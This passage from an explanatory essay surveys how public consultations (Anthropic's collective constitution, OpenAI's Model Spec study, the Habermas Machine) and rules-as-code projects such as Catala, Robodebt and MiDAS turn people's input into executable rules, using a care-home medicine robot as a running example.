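In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, used Polis to write principles for a chatbot. CIP calls such projects alignment assemblies, meaning public consultations meant to shape how an AI system behaves or who governs it. CIP saw Anthropic's training method, constitutional AI, as a promising place to start because it uses written principles to steer a model. The model compares possible responses and chooses the one that better fits a principle, and developers use these choices to train it.

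Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, report that 1,002 American adults took part. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, but the organizers admitted only people who had both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team then turned the results into principles:

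1. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything.
2. The team ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and kept the highest until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score to qualify was 0.723.
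3. Three people merged similar statements. "AI should be easily understandable" and a request for clear and concise answers became a single principle.
4. The team reworded the results as instructions that mostly begin, "Choose the response that …"

This produced 75 principles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off had no independent justification. They chose it so that the list would match the length of Anthropic's constitution, which let them train and compare two models fairly. Polis had found two opinion groups. With four, a statement with 90 percent support in each would have scored 0.66 and missed the cut-off.

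Merging the statements removed some of their content. One participant wanted the AI to "show concern for all" and to stick with facts instead of injecting its opinion, but the merged version kept only the preference for facts over opinion. The constitution also omits a question on which people clearly disagreed. One statement put the common good ahead of individual rights and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, but neither had enough support across the groups to be included. Huang and colleagues left the model to make trade-offs between the remaining principles.

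The rewording also changed the logic. A participant wrote, "The AI should always identify itself as AI immediately." A computer could check something close to that:

□(first_reply → identifies_as_AI)

Under the final principle, the model must choose the response that "most identifies" itself as coming from an AI, even if both responses hide this. This format suits training, which needs comparisons, but no single conversation can violate the principle, so a verifier cannot check for violations.

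Participants voted on one another's statements, but Huang and colleagues describe no stage at which participants reviewed the 75 principles. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) compares these with the company's own 58 principles and reports that roughly half the concepts overlap. The public's version focuses more on objectivity and on people with disabilities.

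The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's principles showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness but slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's principles for harmlessness.

Individual answers sometimes differed more. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it wasn't, while the other declined to give a view. Asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model replied "Absolutely!" and said that more data made it smarter. Huang and colleagues link this answer to a principle that favors responses showing "learning from mistakes and improvement." The people who voted for that principle presumably wanted the chatbot to improve, not just talk about improving.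 They might have noticed the problem had they seen this answer, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behavior in future.

CIP has since run Global Dialogues, a series of consultations about AI with people in many countries. CIP collects participants' opinions but doesn't ask them to approve a finished rule.

### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

OpenAI started with examples instead of principles. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports the company's study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their rankings. Participants didn't read OpenAI's Model Spec, a long document that describes how the company's models should behave.

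OpenAI then had a language model rank the same responses by following the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time, and disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. The 80 percent is a weak measure of support for the Spec, because earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model interpreted it. That training could have led the model to agree with people even where the text is unclear.

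OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a language model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a language model judged whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed, and the automated method missed, that people would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

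OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. The company acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with participants, and that it would have to ask them to find out whether it had understood them. Earlier pilots may have come closer to such a check. In February 2025, OpenAI described studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as well as model behavior.

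Ranking examples lets people judge behavior without reading a long document, but it hides the side effects of applying the same judgment as a general policy. OpenAI points out that someone who ranks one political answer isn't considering whether the same policy would allow mass manipulation. Similarly, a resident might approve of the robot squeezing past her walker to deliver a painkiller without wanting a rule that allows it in every hallway.

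### Group statements from the Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine gives participants a chance to change the final wording. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments that some of them published in 2024. Groups of up to five people in the UK considered a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each person wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements. Another predicted how each person would rank them, and software combined the predicted rankings as if they were ballots.

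Participants ranked the leading statements themselves, criticized the winner, and then ranked a set of revised statements. The exercise took about 15 minutes per question. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and preferred the revisions to the first versions. Groups were also less divided at the end than at the start. The first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers, while the revisions gave minority opinions somewhat more weight.

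These participants never spoke to one another, so they had no chance to build trust. The system also relies on predicting their preferences, and Tessler and colleagues warn that its predictions may be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English.

A more serious worry for anyone writing rules is that people may approve vague statements more readily than precise ones. Residents would probably endorse "The robot should deliver medicine promptly while keeping everyone safe," because each could interpret "promptly" differently. Tessler and colleagues found the statements informative in small groups, but caution that seeking approval from large groups could produce short, bland text.

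An experiment with simulated people supports the concern. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 discussions in which AI agents represented invented people and drafted policies in ordinary prose. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. When the researchers instead had the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, the results varied more and the risk of dissatisfaction rose. A care home could use the same method by having the group agree on a number of minutes.

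For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues propose working in layers. A thousand people would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then across each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the ten clusters. People could inspect the statement at every level, which is easier than checking one summary of 1,000 opinions. But the hearing-aid problem might come up at only two of the 100 tables, and nobody has yet shown that it would remain in the statement after two more rounds of looking for common ground.

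### What breadth and depth each buy

The People's Panel on AI gave 11 people four days. The table compares it with the median Polis conversation, assuming seven-hour days, ten seconds per vote, and pay of $15 an hour:

| | People's Panel | Median Polis conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 | 332 |
| Time per participant | 28 hours | 5.4 minutes |
| Pay per participant | $420 | $1.35 |
| Total time | 308 hours | 30 hours |
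| Chance of including nobody with a concern that one person in 200 has | 95% | 19% |

The real difference in cost is probably larger, because a panel also needs travel, rooms and facilitators. But cost per participant is a poor measure of value, because a supplier needs many short answers to set a threshold but may learn more about exceptions from a few long conversations.

The last row also makes the online consultation look better than it is, because people can have a concern without writing it down. In Taiwan, only about 100 of the nearly 2,000 participants submitted a statement. If one in 20 people with a rare concern writes about it, the chance that a conversation of 332 people misses it rises from 19 percent to 92 percent, almost as high as for the panel. Organizers can get more statements from participants. In Anthropic's consultation, participants submitted more than one each on average,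 though moderators then removed most of them.

AI summaries can lose rare concerns that a large consultation has collected. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 describe its effects on one immigrant neighborhood. A summary might group them under "community impact" or leave them out. Weinberg would disqualify any tool that preserves rare and dissenting contributions less well than human summarizers do.

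A large consultation can still be unrepresentative. If residents have to answer on a tablet, those who can't use one will be missing whether the sample is 100 or 100,000. A panel's organizers can at least draw names by lot and help people take part.

In-depth deliberation is most clearly better than a large online consultation when people need to learn something before answering. Deliberative polls are designed to show what people would think if they knew more. Polis can't show this because it collects one vote per statement and doesn't require a briefing.

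AI representatives might offer some depth at lower cost. Anthis and colleagues had 746 people try three ways of dividing an AI safety budget. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when each person joined a discussion with four AI agents, 6.9 when an agent interviewed the person and then argued on their behalf, and 6.1 when a single AI took the person's input and decided alone.

Participants' preferred budgets shifted by 15.4 percentage points after they took part directly and by 13.9 after an agent represented them. These shifts don't show that participants became better informed. Some of the change may have been inconsistency, since the experiment had no group that simply answered twice. Participants also never deliberated with other humans, so the study is weak evidence of what a panel would do.

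### Who can tilt the result

An open online consultation is easier to flood than a panel chosen by lot. Five accounts voting "pass" on a new Polis statement could bury it, just as the five residents without hearing aids did. A robot supplier could also share the link mainly with homes that like its product. Gelauff excluded two conversations over concerns about vote integrity, but subtler campaigns would be harder to spot.

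Organizers can also influence the outcome in less visible ways. They wrote a median of 23 opening statements per conversation, and in about half of the conversations whose moderation policy is known, new statements stayed hidden until a moderator approved them. Participants never learned whether a moderator had accepted their statements, so a supplier could reject "The home should hire another nurse instead" without the author knowing.

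AI representatives bring a different problem. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence over the final budget if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. A resident who knew this could tell her agent to cooperate less. Eighty percent of the human participants said they were moderately or extremely worried about people manipulating such a system.

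Panels are vulnerable mainly to whoever writes the briefing and chooses the experts. An outsider would struggle to pack a randomly selected panel, but one persuasive member can affect a group of 11 far more than one voter can a conversation of 332.

### Collecting widely, then settling the wording

The fairest way to compare the two methods would be to run both on the same question, and two projects came close. In one, Austria held a national climate assembly over six weekends in 2022 alongside five Polis conversations, which according to Gelauff engaged more than 5,000 people. The conversations were meant to inform the assembly, so the assembly's conclusions aren't an independent check on what the conversations found.

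*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a Taiwanese project on AI regulation in which 104 people voted on Polis and 44 attended a workshop in Taipei three days after the count. The online results guided the workshop. The 44 attendees had volunteered to attend, so any difference between the two groups might reflect who came rather than what they discussed.

Both projects gathered opinions online and then worked through them in a meeting, which seems the right order for the care-home robot. The supplier could ask residents, relatives and night staff in many homes what might go wrong. It could use votes to settle matters of taste, such as whether the robot should play music, but it should pass every plausible hazard to the panel, including the one involving hearing aids, however few people mentioned it.

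A panel chosen by lot would spend its time on the wording. With an engineer present, its members could decide whether a wait begins when a resident asks or when the dose is due, and whether telling a nurse counts as dealing with a delay. They could also write an exception for residents who can't hear the robot. Setting the probability threshold would still require a larger survey, which could use the panel's definitions.

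Finally, the supplier could send each draft rule back to the people whose concerns led to it, with a few examples of what it allows and forbids. Weinberg recommends something similar for AI summaries, letting participants see how the software categorized their input and flag mistakes. The resident with the hearing aids might read that the robot will flash a light before entering her room, and reply that she won't see it while she's asleep. The panel would then have to meet again, so the supplier should not disband it until the replies are in.

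## What happened when legislation was written as code

Legislators already do much of what a residents' panel would do for the medicine robot. They argue over wording, add exceptions and vote on the result. For about 40 years, programmers have been turning legislation into computer programs, an approach governments now call rules as code. This is the longest record of turning publicly agreed wording into executable rules, and some of the programs have decided who received money from the state.

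### One clause of the British Nationality Act

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated most of the UK's 1981 citizenship law into Prolog, a programming language built from "if" rules. Clause 1(1) covers people born in the country:

| What the clause requires | The program |
|---|---|
| A person is a British citizen if | x is a British citizen |
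| she was born in the UK | if x was born in the U.K. |
| on a date | and x was born on date y |
| no earlier than the day the act took effect | and y is after or on commencement |
| and a parent was then a citizen or settled in the UK | and x has a parent who qualifies under 1.1 on date y |

Other rules define a qualifying parent. A user could ask whether Peter was a citizen on a certain date, and the program would work backward through the conditions, prompt for any missing facts, and show which rules led to its answer.

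This first version was inadequate. Clause 1(3) applies only to people who aren't citizens under the earlier subsections, so the program also had to record when, and under which section, each person became a citizen. A later section allows children to become legitimate when their parents marry, which affects who counts as a father. The team therefore had to add a date to "parent" and change every rule that used the word.

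Fariba Sadri, then a student, coded about 50 of the act's 73 pages in two months without legal help. The team found less ambiguity than it had expected. It left phrases such as "good character" undefined and had the program give conditional answers, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character, which a person still had to judge.

Missing information caused more trouble, because Prolog treats anything it can't prove as false. The act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK is a citizen "unless the contrary is shown." If nobody knows who the parents are, a straightforward encoding can't prove that either of them qualifies, so it treats both as unqualified and denies the baby citizenship, contradicting the act's presumption. A care home could make a similar mistake with the rule "The robot may enter unless the resident objects," which would let the robot in when the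 resident is asleep and hasn't objected.

Under the same clause, if the parents turn up later and neither qualifies, the reason for the child's citizenship disappears. Sergot and colleagues found no provision for this in the act, which was already law by then. When the team demonstrated the program in January 1984, officials who had worked on the act remarked that such a tool could help with drafting.

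### OpenFisca, Better Rules and Catala

OpenFisca, an open-source platform that began in France in 2011, represents tax and benefit law as code. Programmers write a formula for each quantity, such as a household's family benefit, and store rates and thresholds with the dates when they apply. Anyone can then calculate what a household should receive, or what it would receive after a reform.

New Zealand's Better Rules project tried to move the coding earlier, while the wording could still change. In 2018, policy analysts, legislative drafters and programmers spent three weeks on existing laws, including one that gives low-income homeowners a rebate on local property taxes. They mapped the concepts and decisions together, then used the map to write both plain-language rules and code. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), government programs in New Zealand, France and Germany have used visual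 decision trees so that drafters who can't program can model rules themselves. These trees grow very quickly when exceptions have their own exceptions.

Catala, a programming language for legislation, handles exceptions differently. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, demonstrate it on a section of US tax law about selling a home. A seller can usually exclude up to $250,000 of profit from taxable income, but a later paragraph raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples. Statutes tend to give the general rule first and the exceptions afterward, while programmers often have to list the special cases first. In Catala, they can keep the order of the law. Slightly simplified, the code is:

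definition gain_cap equals $250,000

exception definition gain_cap under condition paragraph_A_applies consequence equals $500,000

If no exception applies, Catala uses the general rule. If one applies, it replaces the general rule. If two apply and the programmer hasn't ranked them, the program stops with an error. The medicine robot could have a general limit of 30 minutes, with one exception for severe pain and another for a broken elevator:

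| Situation | Limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 30 minutes |
| Resident in severe pain | 10 minutes |
| Elevator broken | 60 minutes |
| Resident in severe pain and elevator broken | Error |

The error is useful during drafting because it forces people to decide which exception takes priority. For a robot waiting at the elevator, that decision must already have been made.

A Catala file places each paragraph of the law directly above its code, so a lawyer and a programmer can work through the two together. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with lawyers to code about 15 percent of the home-sale section. Part of the work was making hidden details explicit. For example, a regulation defines "2 years" as 730 days, and the periods when the seller owned the home and lived in it don't have to overlap.

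They also coded the French family benefits. Their results matched the official simulator's on the cases they could compare, but when they read the OpenFisca code behind it, they found that it left out an exception for families with one child in France's overseas territories, who aren't subject to an income cap. OpenFisca then corrected the error.

Reading the code was less effective in a small study of 18 law students who had never programmed. The researchers gave them part of the home-sale code with a planted error, a "≥" instead of a "≤." After an introduction and a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of the seven had spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues call this very encouraging after a two-hour course, but the same mistake in the medicine rule would turn "within 30 minutes" into "after 30 minutes or more."

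### How far separate coders agree

Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, asked three legally trained research assistants to code the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act. In the first week, they worked alone. In the second, they coded different sections after a two-hour meeting to agree on names for the basic facts. Software then measured how many facts and rules each pair of coders had in common:

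| Average agreement | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts, as written | 4% | 58% |
| Basic facts, after clean-up | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1% |
| Rules, after clean-up | 17% | 39% |

The clean-up standardized things like spelling, verb tense and structure, so much of the apparent disagreement was about style, as was some of what remained. For example, to exclude computer programs from a right, one coder put "not" in a single rule and another wrote three rules with the same effect. The 39 percent therefore doesn't mean that the coders would have decided 61 percent of cases differently. Running every version on the same cases and counting the conflicting results would be a better measure, but the team did only preliminary testing with cases.

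Other differences did affect the law's meaning. One provision lists matters that someone "shall" consider when deciding whether a use of copyrighted work is fair. Two coders encoded these as obligations and the third didn't. One coder also merged "research or study" into a single fact, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately.

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) repeated the exercise with two groups of four law students in Bangladesh, who learned a step-by-step method for naming facts and building rules. When the groups worked independently, they agreed on 18 percent of rules, or 38 percent if different wordings with the same meaning counted as agreement. When researchers monitored the work, the figures were 87 and 97 percent. However, the monitored work covered different sections from the independent work, the monitors may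 have steered both groups toward the same reading, and groups that agree can still both be wrong.

### Programmers interpreting a bankruptcy law

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, watched 15 teams build an online tool from a short extract of US bankruptcy law. The tool had to show people whether they would still owe debts from fraud, family support such as alimony, and student loans after bankruptcy. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student.

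The law treats each kind of debt separately, which should have been easy to code. Only two of the 15 tools handled this correctly and completely, one from each type of team. Several teams thought that people could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. One programmer said this "doesn't seem right" but followed what the text seemed to mean.

The law students generally understood the law, but their outlines and flowcharts often left gaps that the programmers filled by guessing. In half of the mixed teams, the law student didn't take part in testing. Participants didn't recognize the errors in their own tools.

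The extract also lets a court cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship," a phrase that judges have to interpret. Most US courts use a strict three-part test, while some use a more lenient one that considers all relevant circumstances. None of the computer science teams recognized the phrase as ambiguous. Six repeated it and left users to interpret it, two used an unrelated legal definition, and one dropped the exception, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to cancel. Five of the six mixed teams used the courts' tests but interpreted them strictly. The sixth left the question to an outside attorney.

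The participants were students with at most five hours to finish, so the results apply better to a weekend hackathon than to a company that has refined its tax software for decades. The way the two successful teams worked may have helped them. In one, two computer scientists disagreed about what the law meant and looked it up. In the other, the law student learned how the code worked, and the programmer kept asking about the law.

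### Language models as coders

Language models make some of the same mistakes. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), models translated legal reasoning problems into code for a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements. After a repair step, all of Claude's code was valid, but 25.5 percent of its answers were still wrong.

Errors like these are hard to notice because the code runs. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes five attempts by a model from January 2024. One program worked, and another called a function that didn't exist, which was easy to catch. The other three ran and passed as correct at first, but were wrong. One contained a check that was always true. Another, about a satellite, used a distance function that ignores height, so an object 400 kilometers up counts as zero meters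 from the ground below it. In a two-story care home, a collision check using the same function would trigger whenever the robot passed directly above a resident. The paper acknowledges that newer models should do better.

Leading models still had trouble with chains of exceptions in July 2026, when *Confidently Wrong* tested them on applying rules directly, without writing code. The rules included British nationality law. The paper argues for encoding such rules formally instead, and the company Aethis is piloting its system on UK immigration cases. The system prepares an evaluation, and a solicitor makes the decision.

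It's also hard to find a trustworthy answer key. If a government's program misapplies the law, a test that uses the program as its answer key will reward a language model for copying the mistake. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) points out that comparable tests have relied on sources such as the government's own code, a calculator or the encodings themselves. The paper also uses records of real outcomes, including insurers' decisions.

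### Robodebt and the missing fortnights

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used automated data-matching to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. By law, unemployment and student benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a total for the year. If someone didn't supply payslips or other details, the system averaged the total over the period and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

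Suppose, as a simplified example, that a benefit is $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100:

benefit = max(0, 500 − 0.5 × max(0, income − 100))

A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job and claims them for the other 13 fortnights. Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| While she was claiming | Actual income | Averaged income |
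|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit for 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |

She received $6,500, which was correct. The averaged figures make it look as if she should have received $650, so she gets a demand for $5,850 that she doesn't owe.

A tester could easily miss the error caused by averaging income. If someone claims all year and earns $400 and $600 in alternate fortnights, the correct benefits are $350 and $250. Averaging gives $300 each fortnight, which adds up to the same total. The error shows up in the total when income varies more, as it often does for people who move in and out of work.

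The scheme raised hundreds of thousands of false debts and led to a class action settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion, according to Witt and colleagues. They describe the legal errors as inadvertent, but a royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not comply with the law. Officials had chosen the wrong rule, replacing the quantity in the statute with one that was easier to get. Because the programmers had not mistranslated that rule, the software could have passed verification against it.

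A robot supplier could make the same substitution by checking only the average wait. If nine residents wait 10 minutes and one waits 110 minutes for a painkiller, the average is 20 minutes. That average meets a 30-minute limit even though one resident waited far longer.

### MiDAS and the unanswered questionnaire

Michigan made a similar mistake with weekly earnings. From October 2013, its MiDAS system looked for fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits. The benefits depended on weekly earnings, but employers reported wages by quarter. The software could spread a quarter's wages evenly across the weeks, then flag a claimant whose own weekly reports didn't match.

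The system then made a second error. Fraud requires intent, so the state needed evidence that the claimant had lied on purpose. MiDAS sent out a questionnaire, and if no reply came within about ten days, it could find the person guilty of fraud automatically. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking. In simplified form, the two rules were:

- Law: false_statement ∧ intent → fraud
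- MiDAS: mismatch ∧ no_reply → fraud

Michigan's unemployment software treated missing information as an answer, as the first encoding of the rule about abandoned babies had. The resulting penalties were as high as four times the disputed benefits. When the state's unemployment agency reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made alone, it concluded that about 93 percent were wrong. In a similar number of cases where a person had played some part, about 44 percent of the findings were still wrong.

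Someone needed to check whether each fact in the program established the corresponding fact in the law. Better translation from English into code wouldn't have fixed either system.

### Does coding hide ambiguity or expose it?

Critics of rules as code argue that programming settles questions that the law deliberately left to human judgment. According to *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022), code is always more specific and less flexible than the law it implements, which lets programmers build in their own interpretation. The mixed teams' strict versions of "undue hardship" support this. A care-home rule might require the robot to give way to "anyone who has difficulty moving around." A nurse can apply that to a resident she has never met, but a programmer might define it by walking speed and leave out a blind man who walks quickly.

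Supporters see the need for precision as an advantage. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) argues that formalizing a body of law forces people to understand it much more deeply. The gap in the nationality act is a good example, and Better Rules was an attempt to find such gaps before a law passes.

Both sides describe something that happens, but the experiments suggest that coding alone doesn't expose ambiguity. The computer scientists coded "undue hardship" without noticing that it was ambiguous. Each copyright coder wrote rules that showed no sign of the other two readings, and the missing obligation became obvious only when the researchers compared the three versions. Disagreement between coders is therefore worth seeking out if it comes early and somebody has the authority to change the wording.

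A care home could have two people formalize the same sentence separately, then ask the residents about any trace on which the two formulas give different results. This wouldn't catch a choice that both people made, such as using average waiting times because the supplier told them to.

How much the critics' objection matters also depends on what the code is for. Diver's *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* places the uses of code in law on a spectrum that includes machine-readable documents and tools for developing policy. A program that tests a draft can misread it without harming anyone, as long as people remain free to ignore the result, but Robodebt's errors harmed people because it sent them bills.

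### Rules without a court

Several of these practices would suit a care home. Its specification could show each formula beneath the sentence it came from, give every exception a priority, and record the date of each change. Sergot and colleagues point out that people who formalize law mostly avoid the hard task of drawing unwritten knowledge out of experts, because the law is already on paper. But residents' concerns often haven't been written down, and nobody has drafted definitions for them, so the home would have less to start with.

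The bigger difference is who corrects mistakes. An encoded statute is only one interpretation of the law, and courts have the final word. A taxpayer who thinks the software used the wrong rate can appeal, and a judge will apply the statute instead of the code. But Witt and colleagues note that Australian courts decide only actual disputes, so a programmer can't ask a judge in advance whether an encoding is right. Someone also has to bring a case, and Robodebt ran for years before the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

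A robot's specification has no authority above it unless people create one. Some users of Ethereum, a blockchain that runs automated contracts, once held that "code is law," meaning that a contract's code should settle any dispute. Then an attacker used a flaw in the code of TheDAO, an investment fund, to take money from it. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* explains that the flaw counted as a feature under that principle, and that support for the idea declined after the attack.

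The care home could avoid this by specifying in its contract that the residents' approved statement takes priority over the formula, and by naming an independent person who can settle disputes and order changes. That would help more with a rule that makes deliveries late than with one that permits a collision. Australia could refund the people it had wrongly charged, but the care home could not undo a resident's broken hip, so a safety rule needs more checking than a benefits rule before anyone relies on it.

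The robot also has less time to consult anyone. A benefits program can leave "good character" blank until an official decides. The robot can similarly call a nurse when it reaches a closed door, but if a resident falls in front of it, it has to act on what the formula already contains.

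## Trials that took people's input through to a working rule

Residents can catch a mistake in the robot's rules before it hurts someone only if the home shows them the finished rules and changes what they object to. Few researchers have turned people's input into a working rule, and fewer have shown those same people the result.

Three projects come closest to turning people's input into a working rule. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) had people connected to a charity build an algorithm for allocating donated food. *AutoTap* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2019) translated people's wishes for their smart homes into temporal logic and then into instructions for the devices. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) had people read bills about AI and suggest changes. Only *AutoTap* produced formal safety rules, and it did not ask people to review the result.

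| | WeBuildAI | AutoTap | AI-Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed | 15 of 23 participants | Nobody | 24 young adults |
| What they reviewed | Their own model, then the combined algorithm's recommendations | | Two bills that legislators had written |
| Form | Graphs, scores and example decisions | | Legal text with an AI's explanations |
| Rounds | Two on their own model, one on the recommendations | None | One per bill |
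| What changed | People adjusted or replaced their models | Nothing | Nothing, because the suggestions went only to the researchers |
| Errors caught | Some in individual models | None by users | Possible gaps in the bills |

### A model of each person's judgment

412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, has volunteers drive surplus food from places such as grocery stores to food pantries, shelters and similar organizations. Dispatchers chose each recipient by hand, and on a busy day one dispatcher might handle more than 100 donations. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20 percent of the recipients got 70 percent of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives, and the staff weren't sure how to balance the two.

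Over a year, Lee and colleagues worked with three employees, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers and six donors. None had a background in programming. Each person's model took three sessions:

1. Comparisons. Participants saw 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients and chose which one should get a donation. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, poverty rate and the number of weeks since their last donation. Software inferred how much weight each person gave to each factor.
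2. Stated rules. Participants wrote their own scoring rule by assigning points to the same factors. They tried it on three to five new pairs and adjusted it. Afterward, 13 of them answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the first model.
3. Review. Participants judged 50 new pairs. A researcher then showed them both models as graphs, without identifying which was which, and went through every pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. The participant chose the model to use.

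The inferred model gives each recipient a score, which is a weighted sum of the factors. It treats a person's choices as varying around those scores:

P(choose A over B) = Φ((score of A − score of B) / √2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the formula uses a standard scaling. If the scores are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either option. If A scores one unit higher, the person chooses A about 76 percent of the time. One careless answer therefore shifts the weights only slightly, whereas in Roy and Huang's program it could permanently delete the right formula.

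### What people corrected

Stating a rule exposed inconsistencies that people hadn't noticed while judging cases. One volunteer had sometimes favored large organizations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing the rule that size shouldn't matter. People also rejected some preferences in their inferred models, such as a score that rose steadily with an organization's size. Four people chose their stated rules because these were better at weighing what mattered to them and ignoring what didn't.

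Ten of the 15 people who finished chose the inferred model, which many of them had also updated most recently. *WeBuildAI* gives accuracy figures for 14 people. On average, the inferred models matched 83 percent of their new answers and the stated rules matched 78 percent. For one volunteer, the inferred model matched only 56 percent, slightly better than chance.

People don't always want the rule that best matches their answers, though. A man from a recipient organization chose his stated rule, which matched 76 percent of his answers, over an inferred model that matched 90 percent. He thought policy should come from principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case choices. An employee's stated rule favored poorer areas, but her comparisons put more weight on travel time. She chose the model inferred from those comparisons because it reflected what mattered in practice.

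The two methods brought out different views, rather than mistakes that a better interface would fix, and the review let each person see both views and choose. A care home could do the same by asking a resident to state a time limit and judge some deliveries, then showing her every case where her limit and her judgments conflict. It should save some cases for a final check, as Lee and colleagues did, because a rule will fit the examples people used to write it.

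The sessions took each person more than four hours in total, and eight of the 23 dropped out before the review. The models of those who dropped out still went into the final algorithm. On a newer platform, *Habermolt* (2026), an AI agent interviews each user and deliberates on the user's behalf, and the user can review and correct the output at any time. However, the platform produces opinions rather than formal rules.

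### Combining the models by vote

For each donation, every model ranks all the possible recipients, and the software combines the rankings with the Borda rule. If there are m recipients, a model gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second, and so on down to zero.

Suppose the medicine robot used this method to decide which of three requests to answer first. One resident's model ranks them room 4, room 9, room 12, and another's ranks them room 9, room 12, room 4. Room 9 wins with three points, ahead of room 4 with two and room 12 with one.

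All but one of the participants thought votes should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave 46 percent of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24 percent to recipients, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Since the staff's share went to only three people, each employee had about 15 votes out of 100, and each donor had fewer than two.

Like the principles in Anthropic's public constitution, the vote favors some options over others but forbids none, so the ranking it produces is not a safety requirement. If someone in room 4 needs a painkiller and most models give pain little weight, room 4 can lose every vote without any rule being broken. The algorithm suits questions of priority, such as who goes first, but would need a separate rule to guarantee that nobody waits more than 30 minutes.

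### Fairer allocations and more trust

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had done:

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the least-served half of recipients | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
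| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Picking recipients at random would have been even more equal, with a score of 32, so the first two rows alone don't show that participants' views made a difference. The shift toward poorer areas is better evidence, because random choice wouldn't favor them. But these results came from a simulation that applied only some of the constraints dispatchers face. Lee and colleagues planned to deploy the algorithm afterward.

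In a fourth session, participants saw how their own model compared with the average for each group, then tried the tool that dispatchers would use. The tool listed 12 recommended recipients, each with its vote score and its average rank in each group, and left the decision to a person. Seven participants also wanted to see each group's first choice, which often wasn't among the 12.

All the participants said the process made them trust the algorithm and the charity more and see both as fairer. Seeing the other groups' models had more mixed effects. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but found that many didn't. One volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that the staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, though she still considered the algorithm fair.

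These are interview answers from people who had spent hours with the researchers, and there was no comparison group. One donor said he trusted the algorithm partly because he had come to know and trust the people building it. Another participant was "okay with it" because they couldn't think of an alternative to the Borda rule, which is weaker than endorsement. The people who eat the donated food took no part, and Lee and colleagues relied on staff at the recipient organizations to represent them.

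### Safety rules for a smart home

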